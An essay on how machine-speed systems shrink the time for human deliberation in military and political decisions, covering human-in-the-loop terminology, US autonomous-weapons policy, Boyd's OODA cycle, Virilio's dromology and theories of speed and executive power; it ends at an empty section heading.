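# Deliberation time in political and military decisions made at machine speed

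## What deliberation time is and how it can be measured

Deliberation time is the time a person or group has to weigh reasons and alternatives before a decision takes effect, while still being able to decide otherwise. Leaders and commanders have long wanted more of it. Over the past several decades, missile-warning networks, automated trading programs, ship-defence systems and software that proposes targets have taken over many of the steps before a decision, and some of the decisions themselves. These systems work far faster than people can check them. How much time remains for judgement depends partly on how it is measured.

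Suppose an officer on an eight-hour shift must approve or reject every target that a computer proposes, and the computer proposes 300. She has an average of 96 seconds for each. Her screen shows a location, a photograph and a score, but the files containing the intelligence behind the score would take her ten minutes to read. She approves the target, and the log records a human decision. She broke no rule and had full authority to refuse, but she didn't have time to read the files and find out whether she should.

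### Deliberation and the time around it

Deliberation means weighing reasons and alternatives before a decision, alone or with others, with a real possibility of deciding otherwise. That possibility matters as much as the time spent. A lawyer who studies a strike plan for an hour, knowing that her superiors will ignore any objection, has not deliberated in this sense.

The decision window is the time between when information reaches a decision-maker and the last moment a decision can change what happens. It closes before the event. If a missile will land thirty minutes after the warning and an order takes five minutes to carry out, the window closes twenty-five minutes after the warning.

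Review time is the time a person spends examining a case or a machine's recommendation. It may be much shorter than the window: a reviewer with an hour available may look for only twenty seconds because of fatigue, habit or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it). A long window is therefore poor evidence of careful review. A person can also review without deliberating, for example by spending two minutes confirming that the coordinates match the photograph but never considering whether to strike.

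A veto window is the time a supervisor has to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. If the supervisor runs out of time, the weapon fires, whereas a weapon that needs approval does not fire without it. The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition does not require that operators be able to stop every shot. A gun that fires its first burst before anyone can react has a veto window of zero for that burst, but it could still meet the definition if the operator can halt it soon enough afterwards. The directive sets no minimum time in seconds or minutes.

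### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for a person's place in an automated process dates back to at least 1965, when a review for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, according to *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's case against the term (DiNapoli, 2026). Human Rights Watch gave the military version its common three-category form in 2012. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and uses force with no human input.

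American official terms classify these weapons differently. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, which roughly matches a human in the loop. But *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), pointed out that the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons includes those that a person supervises and can stop.

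The directive also defines a specific group narrowly, so that it includes a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. An order to engage any aircraft of a given model would be closer to advance authorisation, in which a human approves a class of actions, with limits, before the individual cases arise.

DiNapoli objects that whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The same ambiguity arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside piloted ones. The pilot "calls plays" and the software carries them out. Some would place that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who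 gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

DiNapoli's other complaint, that the loop sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement, is more relevant to time. The officer with 300 targets is in the loop by any definition. A supervisor on the loop with five minutes to stop a strike has more time for judgement than she does, although the labels suggest the reverse. The loop categories describe who must act before force is used, but not how long that person has to decide.

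These measures also leave out what people decided earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of autonomous systems to mission command, in which a commander sets out the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates make the local decisions. On that model, much of the deliberation takes place before the operation, when there is more time, but the commander deliberates without knowing the facts of the particular case.

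Official usage is inconsistent. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the directive's 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. The 2023 version likewise calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Yet officials constantly talk about the loop in public, and some have argued that humans should leave it. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance".

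According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg News report on NDTV, revised US targeting doctrine foresees a change from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. The time a person now has to decide whether to approve an action would then become the time they have to veto it. This vision appears in a chapter on the future, and the doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight.

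### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle

A theory from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, supports the military preference for speed. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often shortened to OODA. A pilot sees an opponent turn, uses training and expectations to interpret the turn, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. This changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. If one pilot completes the cycle faster, the other keeps responding to positions the first has already left, and falls further behind with every round. Military staffs have since applied the idea to whole armies.

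Deliberation happens in the orienting and deciding steps of Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. Computers shorten the collection and sorting of information much more than they shorten a person's thinking, so thinking takes up a larger share of the cycle. In a hypothetical cycle, collecting and relaying information takes 20 minutes, thinking takes 5 and carrying out the order takes 2, so thinking fills less than a fifth of the 27 minutes. If software cuts the collecting and relaying to 1 minute, the cycle lasts 8 minutes and thinking fills more than half of it. The commander now looks like the cause of the delay, despite thinking as quickly as before. Boyd put great weight on orientation, and a force that hurries through that step may only act sooner on a mistaken picture of the situation.

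### Two calculations

For a single event, such as a warning of attack, the arithmetic is a subtraction:

time to deliberate = decision window − time used to assess and relay the information

The time available for a decision starts when the information first enters the deciding organisation, for instance at a radar operator's console, rather than when it reaches the leader. Suppose 20 minutes are available, analysts need 7 to judge whether the warning is genuine, and reaching and briefing the leader takes 5. That leaves 8 minutes, so if four advisers each speak for 2 minutes, the leader has no time left to think alone.

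Because assessment and relay take roughly the same time however short the window is, a modest reduction in the window comes entirely out of deliberation time. If the window shrinks by a quarter, from 20 minutes to 15, deliberation time falls by more than 60 per cent, from 8 minutes to 3. With a 10-minute window, deliberation time is minus 2 minutes, meaning the chance to act passes before the briefing ends. Faster assessment leaves more time to deliberate, but if analysts save that time by skipping checks, the leader has worse information to work with.

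For a stream of cases the calculation is a division:

average review time = reviewers × working time ÷ cases

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours have 4,800 minutes in total, or 16 minutes for each of 300 cases. A single reviewer, like the officer described above, has 480 minutes, or 1.6 minutes per case. If two of the ten reviewers must examine each case separately, each of them has only 8 minutes per case.

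The result is an upper limit on the average, since nobody works eight hours without meals, interruptions or paperwork. The average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time among cases. A reviewer could spend one minute on each of 280 cases and ten minutes on each of the other 20, and the average would still be 1.6 minutes. This might be sensible if she could tell the difficult cases from the easy ones at a glance. If she relies on the machine's score to sort them, an error in the score can leave a difficult case with only one minute of review.

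The time available for each case also depends on when cases arrive. If 60 of the 300 cases arrive in one hour and cannot wait, a lone reviewer has one minute for each, whatever the daily average. If each case also has its own deadline, as when a vehicle will soon drive away, the time available is the reviewer's time per case or the time left before the deadline, whichever is shorter.

### What sets the window

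A decision can be urgent because of a weapon's flight time, the number of cases awaiting review, or the wish to act before a rival does. Of these, physics fixes only the flight time. An anti-ship missile that travels at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, and no order or agreement made after the launch will slow it. But the defenders' warning time also depends on which sensors people chose to give them, and a sensor that detected the same missile at 90 kilometres would give them 300 seconds.

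The number of cases each reviewer handles depends on staffing and on how fast cases arrive. If software raises the daily count from 300 to 3,000, keeping the 16-minute average requires 100 reviewers instead of 10. A commander could add reviewers, slow the software or have it propose only the stronger cases. If the commander does none of these, the average falls to 1.6 minutes, even though no one has decided that this is enough time.

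Both pressures appear in the US directive. The Department of Defense exempts certain defensive weapons from its special senior review, including operator-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select objects rather than people as targets. A time-critical attack leaves little time before impact, and a saturation attack presents too many targets at once. An attack is often both. If twenty of the missiles described above come over the horizon at once, one operator has five seconds for each.

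In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson argues that military advantage is shifting from the side with more firepower to the side that can make coherent decisions before its adversary can adapt. In her example, an AI system detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait, and within minutes political leaders have a brief with recommended responses and confidence scores, though the meaning of the movements is still uncertain. No attack is under way, but rivalry makes the leaders feel hurried because they fear that waiting will lose them the advantage. If the other side reasons the same way, each has grounds to strike early even when neither wants a war.

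Watson offers this as an argument, without measurements. Leaders can go on misjudging what they lose by waiting for longer than they can misjudge when a missile will arrive. Watson also recognizes the danger in her premise, and argues that speed needs governing because unlimited acceleration erodes stability in a crisis.

The source of the time pressure determines whether faster technology gives a decision-maker longer to deliberate. When a missile's flight sets the window, faster analysis leaves more minutes for the decision. When rivalry sets it, the saved time tends to go into acting sooner, which leaves the decision-maker no extra time. Official language can blur the difference. In the doctrine that NDTV describes, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI together "may require" completely autonomous systems. Part of that speed will come from how fast weapons fly, but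 part of it rests on a forecast of what rivals will choose to build. One way to identify the source of the pressure is to ask whether, if the decision took ten more minutes, a missile would land, a queue would lengthen, or a rival might move first.

### How far to trust the evidence

Almost nobody publishes a record of how long people spend on such decisions, so the figures come from sources of uneven quality. Official inquiries are the most reliable source on a particular event, because investigators can question those involved and compare their memories with logs of when an alert appeared and when someone responded. But the institution at fault often runs the inquiry and withholds parts of the result. Inquiries also tend to follow accidents, so they reveal less about routine operations.

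Averages calculated from totals come next. Anyone can repeat the division, and if the totals are sound, the result is a reliable upper limit on the average deliberation time. The least certain figure is usually the number of reviewers, which armed forces seldom disclose. An average also doesn't show how much attention any particular case received.

Anonymous testimony is weaker evidence than both, though it may be the only evidence available about secret operations. Outsiders cannot question the witness, who may have served in one unit for a few weeks and may want to accuse someone or excuse himself. The testimony is more credible when people who served separately give similar figures, or when the armed force disputes the interpretation but not the figures.

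Policy statements are the weakest evidence of how long people deliberate. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This describes the person's role but not how long they have to decide, and it could be true of an officer with 96 seconds per target.

Experiments do not belong on the same scale, because they measure how haste affects judgement, not how long a real crew has. They are the best evidence of that effect, because researchers can give people more or less time and count their mistakes. Volunteers in a laboratory face no enemy and no consequences, so their results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in combat.

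## Virilio's claim that instant transmission erodes political deliberation

Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and philosopher of technology, argued that fast weapons and instant communication take away the time that politics needs. He made this claim most fully in *Speed and Politics* (Virilio, 2006), first published in French in 1977, especially in its last part, "The State of Emergency". Missiles were his main example, but he applied the claim to politics in general. He thought a leader with no time to consult anyone or to refuse was more like a test pilot than a statesman.

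Virilio's interest in speed came out of war. The destruction of Nantes when he was ten marked him for life, according to *Pure Jet Lag* (2018), an essay in The Philosophical Salon written after his death. His first major book was a study of the bunkers the German army left along the French coast. He concluded that cities were garrisons before they were markets, which helps explain why he looks first at armies, even when his subject is television or the stock market.

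### Dromology and the politics of time

Virilio studied how the speed at which people, weapons, goods and messages move affects who holds power. He called this subject dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or racecourse. A king whose horsemen can reach a rebellious province in two days controls it more firmly than one whose horsemen need ten, even if both have an equal legal claim to it. *Dromocratic teletopy and status of man* quotes a passage from *Pure War*, a book of conversations, in which Virilio says that power depends first on speed and only then on wealth. In *Beyond Postmodernism*, the sociologist John Armitage reports a milder position, that Virilio wanted a political economy of speed in addition to that of wealth. The claim that instant transmission erodes political deliberation requires only the milder position.

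In Virilio's dromology, strategy was for centuries mainly about territory. Rivers, walls and distance slowed an attacker, and a retreating army could give up ground to gain time. Aircraft and missiles made ground worth much less, because any place could strike any other within minutes, and time to react became scarce. Virilio calls this a move from geopolitics to "chronopolitics", a politics of time. In the 1982 conversations of *Pure War*, which he and Lotringer resumed in 2007 in *Pure War, New Edition*, he located politics less in physical space than in the "time systems" that technologies such as telecommunications and aircraft administer. He put the point more bluntly in a 2002 video conference with the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove, saying in *Konflikte* that "the loss of distance is in a way the loss of politics" (Virilio and de Kerckhove, 2002).

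Virilio uses "vector" for anything that travels along a path, and in *Speed and Politics* he lists the airplane, the rocket and the airwaves together as examples of supersonic vectors. This broad usage causes trouble later, because a faster rocket shortens the time a leader has to think, while a faster radio warning of the rocket lengthens it.

### The missile warning times in *Speed and Politics*

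Virilio supports the claim with warning times. In 1962, he writes, the United States and the Soviet Union each had fifteen minutes' warning of a nuclear attack, and Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the American warning to thirty seconds. By 1972 the normal warning was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for weapons launched from satellites. He expected further progress to bring the warning time below one minute. At that point the head of state would lose the "power of reflection and decision", and a few computer programs would decide whether to go to war.

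Virilio gives no source for these numbers, and the thirty seconds cannot be a flight time. Havana is about 1,800 kilometres from Washington, so a missile would have to travel at 60 kilometres a second to arrive that quickly. The warhead of an intercontinental missile travels at roughly 7. The figure makes sense only if nobody detects the missile until the end of its flight. That was a real danger in 1962, because the main American warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union. But in that case, the direction of the radars shortened the warning as much as the speed of Soviet missiles did. Elsewhere Virilio writes that the new weapons reduce the time for political decision "to nothing", a stronger claim than his own figures support.

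The Cuban crisis unfolded slowly, over thirteen days. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the launch sites before most of the missiles were ready, and President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade. Virilio sums up the outcome of the crisis as the installation of the "hot line", a direct link between the two governments. But the governments agreed on the link only in June 1963, partly because their messages during the crisis had been too slow. One letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken Washington roughly half a day to receive and translate.

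Virilio can answer that he was writing about the next crisis. In his account, Kennedy found the loss of warning time unacceptable and risked a war to prevent it. If so, the thirteen days of deliberation in 1962 were partly about keeping enough warning time to deliberate in future crises. The episode shows that a leader can consider warning time worth defending, but not that it was decisive, because Kennedy had other motives, including his credibility with allies and voters.

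Virilio interprets the 1972 arms agreements similarly. An effective missile defence would have to fire so soon after detection that a leader might need to let the lowest-ranking crews launch interceptors on their own authority. He argues that Washington and Moscow gave up missile defence to avoid this, and that the agreements protected a "properly 'human' political power" more than they limited the number of weapons. He overstates how much they gave up, since the treaty allowed each side two defensive sites. Even so, by his own account, the two governments foresaw that they would lose control of the decision to fire and negotiated to keep it.

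### The argument in five premises

Virilio writes in aphorisms and seldom sets out an argument in order. His case can be put as five steps:

1. Distance used to give people time to respond. This is an empirical claim about history.
2. Fast weapons and instant communication remove that time. This is also empirical, and it joins two claims that need separate tests.
3. Political deliberation needs time. This is conceptual, although the amount of time is an empirical matter.
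4. Decisions therefore pass to the military, to the executive or to machines. This is an empirical claim about causes.
5. Politics therefore loses its place. This is mainly conceptual, because it depends on what counts as politics.

### Distance, weapons and messages

Suppose an army crosses a border 300 kilometres from the capital and marches 25 kilometres a day. It will arrive in twelve days. A rider who covers 100 kilometres a day brings the news in three, so the king has nine days to decide what to do. Leaving aside the time needed to carry out his orders, the calculation is:

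decision window = distance ÷ speed of attack − distance ÷ speed of message

Distance gives the king time only because the rider is faster than the army. If both moved at the same speed, he would learn of the invasion only when the army reached his gates, however large his kingdom. Distance could also keep leaders from deciding anything. British and American troops fought at New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. So Virilio is right that territory once gave leaders time, but it gave them less than he suggests because slow messages used up part of it.

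If the king has a telegraph, the news arrives almost at once, and his nine days to deliberate become nearly twelve. If the enemy replaces the army with a missile that covers the 300 kilometres in five minutes, the king has five minutes at most, however fast his communications are. Virilio goes wrong by grouping rockets with airwaves, because faster weapons shorten the decision window while faster messages lengthen it.

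For weapons, at least, Virilio's second premise still holds wherever a defender has already made detection and relay as fast as they can be. Messages now travel at close to the speed of light, so they can hardly get faster, but weapons can still get faster or move closer. Virilio quotes the British general J. F. C. Fuller on an older version of the problem. A soldier could see a javelin coming and raise his shield, but he cannot parry a bullet, and his only protection is to be out of range or in a trench.

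States can also restore the distance between weapons and their targets. Virilio himself notes that the missiles of the American Trident submarine could travel 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for the older Poseidon, so submarines no longer had to patrol close to their targets. He adds that if both sides had kept the new missiles as close as the old ones, the time to decide would have fallen to nothing. The time to decide therefore depended on where the two navies chose to send their submarines, as well as on engineering.

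Virilio's claim about transmission requires some way for faster messages to cause hastier decisions. His own example from 1967 appears to show the reverse. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American reconnaissance ship, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers watching their radar could have taken the aircraft for an attack. Washington explained the flight over the hot line, which reassured Moscow. A letter sent by ship or courier would have arrived too late to help. Although the hot line was fast, it carried written text by teleprinter, so each side could translate a message and think about it before replying.

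Virilio's best reply is that "the immediacy of information immediately creates the crisis". Moscow could be alarmed by the aircraft only because its radar showed them as they turned, so the fast message solved a problem that fast sensing had helped to create. Virilio feared that, as the margin narrowed, computers would exchange the messages as well. His reply is good, but it doesn't show that surveillance shortens deliberation on balance, because a government that sees troops gathering a week before they move gains a week to deliberate.

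Faster transmission can also lead people to send more messages. The Theopolis Institute describes Virilio's "dromological law" that an increase in speed raises the potential for gridlock. Cars, trains and planes have become much faster, but travellers haven't saved time in proportion, because they now wait in traffic jams and airport queues. A leader can similarly run short of attention if ministries respond to faster channels by sending more reports. This law is the best support in Virilio's own work for his view of communication, but the effect depends on how many messages people choose to send.

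His other examples are weaker because they attribute to instant technology events that had slower causes. In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, an interview with Armitage after the war, Virilio said that riots broke out within hours of a television station receiving the video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The beating took place in March 1991, but the riots began almost fourteen months later, after a trial in which a jury acquitted the officers. In the same interview, he blamed the Asian financial crisis on automated trading programs, but that crisis began in 1997 when Thailand let its currency fall after spending much of its foreign reserves to defend it.

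### How much time deliberation needs

Deliberation takes time by definition, since nobody can weigh an alternative before thinking of it. It is harder to say how long a decision needs, and Virilio offers no estimate. Noonan (2019), in *Paul Virilio and the temporal conditions of philosophical thinking*, draws on him to argue that philosophical understanding builds up through patient reflection on the long-term effects of what people do. A leader facing a missile warning needs less reflection than that. Two minutes may be enough to ask whether a second radar confirms the first and to decide to wait, but not to debate whether retaliation would be just.

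Virilio anticipated the objection that leaders can hold that debate in peacetime and authorise a response in advance. He quotes Andrew Stratton's remark, which he calls brilliant, that automation moves human error from the moment of action to the moment of design instead of removing it. Governing would then consist of foreseeing events, simulating them and remembering the simulations.

Planners who can choose among several rules do deliberate, so Virilio goes too far if he means that no politics remains in such a system. But they deliberate about a class of events, and this works best when they have guessed which facts will matter. Suppose officials agree in spring to treat any launch from a certain stretch of sea as an attack. If a single missile is launched from there in autumn, nobody following the rule has a chance to ask why there is only one, even though an attacker would surely have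 fired many.

In his later work, Virilio gave a reason other than lack of time to doubt that people deliberate. According to *Virilio's Parting Song* (Karatzogianni and Robinson, 2019), he held that speed affects politics through emotion, mainly fear, terror, panic and insecurity. He told de Kerckhove that the industrial revolution standardised products and opinions, while the information revolution synchronises them, so that people all over the world see the same images and feel the same thing at the same time. He had already written in a 1995 article, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, that he expected the new technologies to hasten an age in which audience figures and opinion polls "reign supreme".

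A parliament with six months to debate a war might still fail to deliberate if every member is frightened in the same way and nobody dares to propose an alternative, and longer deadlines would not help much. To support Virilio's claim, one would therefore have to show that opinions move together more closely when people receive news at the same time, and that fewer alternatives get a hearing as a result. Virilio instead offers striking cases, chiefly the live broadcast of the attacks of 11 September 2001. De Kerckhove objected that rebelling against globalisation is like rebelling against a tidal wave. Virilio answered that he had nothing against a dialogue among nations and opposed only instantaneity.

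### Where decisions go when time runs short

Virilio gives different answers to the question of who decides once deliberation has become impossible. In most of "The State of Emergency", power passes to a head of state who decides alone and without advice, until automation takes it even from "this last man". In the passage on missile defence, power passes to the crews who must fire at once. Virilio reduces the generals to maintenance work for the head of state. Yet in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the American philosopher Douglas Kellner reads Virilio as claiming that the military comes to control speed and so becomes a dominant power in society.

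These accounts are compatible if the direction depends on how much time is left. With fifteen minutes, there may be time to reach a president but not a legislature, so the president decides. With thirty seconds, there isn't time to reach the president, so a crew or a computer decides. Both cases exclude the people whom the decision-maker would otherwise have consulted. Read this way, the fourth premise is a sensible hypothesis about short decision windows. William Scheuerman and Hartmut Rosa have developed the wider claim that speed favours executives over legislatures in ordinary lawmaking.

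But a government does not have to decide before incoming warheads land. Virilio remarks that a single missile submarine can destroy 500 cities. If enough submarines would survive an attack, a president could wait until the warheads had landed, establish what had happened and respond hours or days later. Launch under attack, which means firing before the warheads arrive, is then a policy that some governments have chosen to keep available. Virilio's defenders can reply that a president who doubts that he or his communications will survive may not feel free to wait. That is a serious reply, but it depends on what leaders believe about their forces, and those beliefs can change even if missile speeds stay the same.

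Virilio's forecast has also proved only partly right. He wrote in 1977 that computers would soon take over the decision to start a nuclear war, but in the United States the president still holds the formal authority. The forecast is closer to the truth for ship defense, where some guns can fire at incoming missiles by themselves because a sailor may be too slow. Virilio could reply that formal authority proves little, because a president who has six minutes, one recommended option and no one to consult may sign the order without deliberating.

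### Whether politics loses its place

Kellner mainly objects that Virilio's view of technology is one-sided. He argues that Virilio, by concentrating on war, comes close to technophobia and misses how computers and new media can free people and make societies more democratic. Kellner also accuses Virilio of treating technology as an autonomous force that shapes society regardless of what people want, and compares him to Jacques Ellul, a French Christian critic of technology whose influence Virilio acknowledged. *Technological Citizenship*, which compares Virilio with the sociologist Manuel Castells, makes the related point that Virilio emphasises the dominance of technological reason, while Castells emphasises that people contest the direction of modern life.

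Much in *Speed and Politics* supports the charge of determinism. Virilio asks whether anyone can deter an enemy from inventing new weapons, and answers "Absolutely not." He describes the arms race as a vicious circle in which all political choice has disappeared. But in the same chapter he credits Kennedy with refusing the missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers with negotiating to keep control of their own decisions. He also says that disarming would mean first of all slowing down, and that a treaty that doesn't limit speed will not limit strategic arms. This advice would be pointless if nobody could follow it. A Bookforum review of *Pure War* notes that he wanted people to make speed a political question.

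Virilio also had an answer to the charge of one-sidedness. In one of his best-known lines, he said that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and he thought that enthusiasts for progress left the shipwrecks out. He told de Kerckhove that new technologies obviously have benefits. This answer is a fair defence of his choice of subject, and Kellner himself counts the harsh writing on military technology among the most valuable parts of Virilio's work. But it is a poor defence of a general conclusion about technology, because studying only the accidents cannot show whether the benefits outweigh them.

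Two political theorists argue that speed can enlarge politics. In a 2000 article, later revised for his book *Neuropolitics*, William Connolly accepts that speed is dangerous in some settings but objects that Virilio lets the military example obscure every other experience of it. When people, images and ideas move quickly across borders, Connolly argues, citizens meet other ways of living and may come to hold their own religion, nationality or idea of the family less dogmatically. They can also join forces with people in other countries against their own governments. The slower politics of territory whose loss Virilio regrets was often a politics of closed communities in which many people had no voice. Simon Glezos, in *The Politics of Speed* (2012), likewise treats acceleration as both a danger and an opportunity, and warns that hostility to speed can feed a resentful and authoritarian politics.

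Much of this disagreement is about different lengths of time. Connolly is thinking of changes in outlook that take years and campaigns that last months. If campaigners in ten countries can answer a government's announcement on the day it appears, they have political power that earlier generations lacked. But they will not take part when a president has six minutes to respond to a warning. Virilio could accept all of Connolly's claims about culture and still hold that the most dangerous decisions escape public debate. He could add that a crowd that gathers in an hour has not necessarily deliberated. Connolly's point would still count against the fifth premise as Virilio states it, because that premise is about politics as a whole, and a lack of debate in the last six minutes does not determine what citizens can do in the years before.

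Whether politics has lost its place then depends largely on whether governments use those years to control speed. In *Speed and Politics*, Virilio calls road speed limits "acts of government". Officials set them in advance and don't have to judge each journey. Governments have occasionally set similar limits on weapons. In 1987, ten years after the book appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including American missiles in West Germany whose short flight time had alarmed Moscow. The treaty was close to what Virilio had asked for, and it lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

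## How speed shifts power between political institutions

William Scheuerman, a political theorist at Indiana University, argues that speed favours executives over legislatures because of how constitutions divide the work of government. His claim is narrower than Virilio's, which covers politics as a whole, and easier to check against events.

### Scheuerman on the separation of powers

Most liberal constitutions separate the powers to make general laws, carry them out and judge disputes. Scheuerman observes that legislators write rules for the future, judges look back at what someone has done, and the executive deals with what is happening now. According to Rhuthmos' summary (2016) of *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), he argues that the executive was supposed to act quickly, while legislatures and courts were supposed to be slower and more thoughtful. Their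 slowness suited the age of the horse and buggy, but he thinks it may now be a liability.

If a parliament takes eight months to pass a law on bank lending, the law will be useful for most of a decade if lending practices change every ten years, but out of date before the final vote if they change every six months. In the second case, members can pass it anyway, start again, or authorise a minister to write rules as needed. The last option is the easiest, and Scheuerman thinks legislators have chosen it repeatedly. In *Globalization and Exceptional Powers*, a 1999 article, he wrote that legislatures had declined "virtually everywhere" in the advanced liberal world while executives collected poorly defined powers to make law.

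He attributes much of the acceleration to capitalism, since firms that produce and sell faster tend to beat their competitors. In *Constitutionalism in an age of speed*, Scheuerman extends the argument to constitutions. Formal amendment is slow because many people must agree to it, so under pressure constitutions tend to change by quicker routes that involve fewer citizens.

In *The challenge of instant democracy* (2023), the political scientist Jan Zielonka uses Scheuerman's argument to explain recent European politics. He writes that during the financial crisis, the migration crisis and the pandemic, executives governed Europe largely by decree, with little public deliberation or parliamentary oversight. He proposes sorting decisions in advance into those that need slow deliberation and those that officials can safely make fast.

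### Rosa on politics falling out of step

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes acceleration in technology, in social change (how often people change jobs, for instance) and in the pace of everyday life. He argues that democratic politics can't keep up, because people still need time to put their case, hear others and reach a compromise. He calls the result desynchronisation, in which markets and technologies change so fast that democratic institutions can no longer steer them. In Torres and Rosa (2021), he calls the hope of curing a shortage of time with better equipment "a complete illusion", because a modern society has to keep speeding up just to maintain its existing institutions.

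Scheuerman argues that speed shifts power from the legislature to the executive, while Rosa argues that it shifts power from the whole government to markets and technology. Both can be right about the same event. In March 2023, as Zielonka recounts, Swiss authorities arranged the merger of the country's two largest banks practically over a weekend. Ministers had far more influence on the outcome than parliament did, but their deadline was set by the opening of the markets on Monday.

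The European Union's AI Act illustrates a weakness in Rosa's account. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months. By then the proposal was out of date, as Rosa would expect. But legislators were still working on it and added rules for such models before adopting the act in 2024, whereas a faster legislature would have passed the outdated version.

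### The case for a fast executive

The complaint that legislatures are too slow for war is older than the US Constitution. At the convention of 1787, Charles Pinckney opposed giving the legislature the power to make war because its proceedings were too slow and it would meet only once a year. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry then proposed replacing "make" war with "declare" war, which left the president free to repel sudden attacks.

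Alexander Hamilton gave the classic defence of executive speed in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. He argued that a single person can decide faster than a group and keep secrets better, and that the country needs both when foreigners attack. But in the same essay he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, because disagreement there promotes deliberation. In No. 69 he reassured readers that the power to declare war would belong to the legislature, unlike in Britain, where it belonged to the king. Hamilton therefore wanted speed in defending the country and conducting a war, but left the decision to start one to the slower legislature.

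Modern defenders of presidential power go further. John Yoo, a law professor who advised the George W. Bush administration, argues in *The Powers of War and Peace* (2005) that a president may begin hostilities alone, and that Congress can restrain him by refusing to fund them. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), hold that legislators and judges should defer to the executive in emergencies because it has the information and can act on it quickly. They are right that delay can also lead to deaths. But the executive usually decides what counts as an emergency, so it can demand deference on a decision that could have waited.

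In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) also denies that haste makes legislatures submissive. He studied three anti-terrorism statutes, each passed less than a year after a major attack, and found that the executive lost control of the politics every time. Congress narrowed the White House's draft before authorising force on 14 September 2001, three days after the 9/11 attacks. In 2005, British MPs refused Tony Blair's request to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and allowed 28. Vermeule grants that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than a rational legislature would give them.

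His cases weaken Scheuerman's claim, because they show that a legislature can act within days and still bargain. Congress was even faster in December 1941, when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But a quick vote leaves little time to consider what the law might later permit. Presidents were still relying on the 2001 authorisation two decades later, including against al-Shabaab in Somalia, a group that didn't exist when Congress passed it.

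### Whether institutions can choose their own speed

The political theorist Michael Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, objects that Scheuerman, Rosa and others treat speed as something that happens to governments. He finds no general link between how fast a problem develops and how hard it is to govern. A state may regulate rapid investment decisions quite effectively while failing to deal with slow problems such as an ageing population or a warming climate.

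Politicians can also act at one speed and appear to act at another. Saward imagines a mayor who promises the public an immediate response while she consults widely in private. He argues that legislative timetables and electoral terms matter only if somebody makes them matter. He therefore treats the pace of democracy as something that can be designed, and lists ways to slow it down where that is useful. Some countries could require committees to examine bills independently of ministers, and others could add a pause for public comment, run a pilot project or hold a referendum in several stages.

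Saward's point about slow problems is good, but he offers his devices as possibilities without testing them. They also suit lawmaking better than the use of force, because a compulsory pause protects deliberation only if nobody can act during it, and a president who commands troops can usually act anyway.

In the research proposal *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, Van Kersbergen writes that acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision" about what drives acceleration and what follows from it, and that work on acceleration's effects on democracy is too speculative to have inspired solid research. He still thinks the underlying dilemma is real and proposes to study it in eight democracies. Executives also gained power in the twentieth century because states built large standing armies and welfare systems, and because disciplined parties helped governments control parliaments.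 To separate these causes from speed, researchers would need to check whether legislatures lost more power in fields that accelerated, such as finance, than in fields that changed slowly.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

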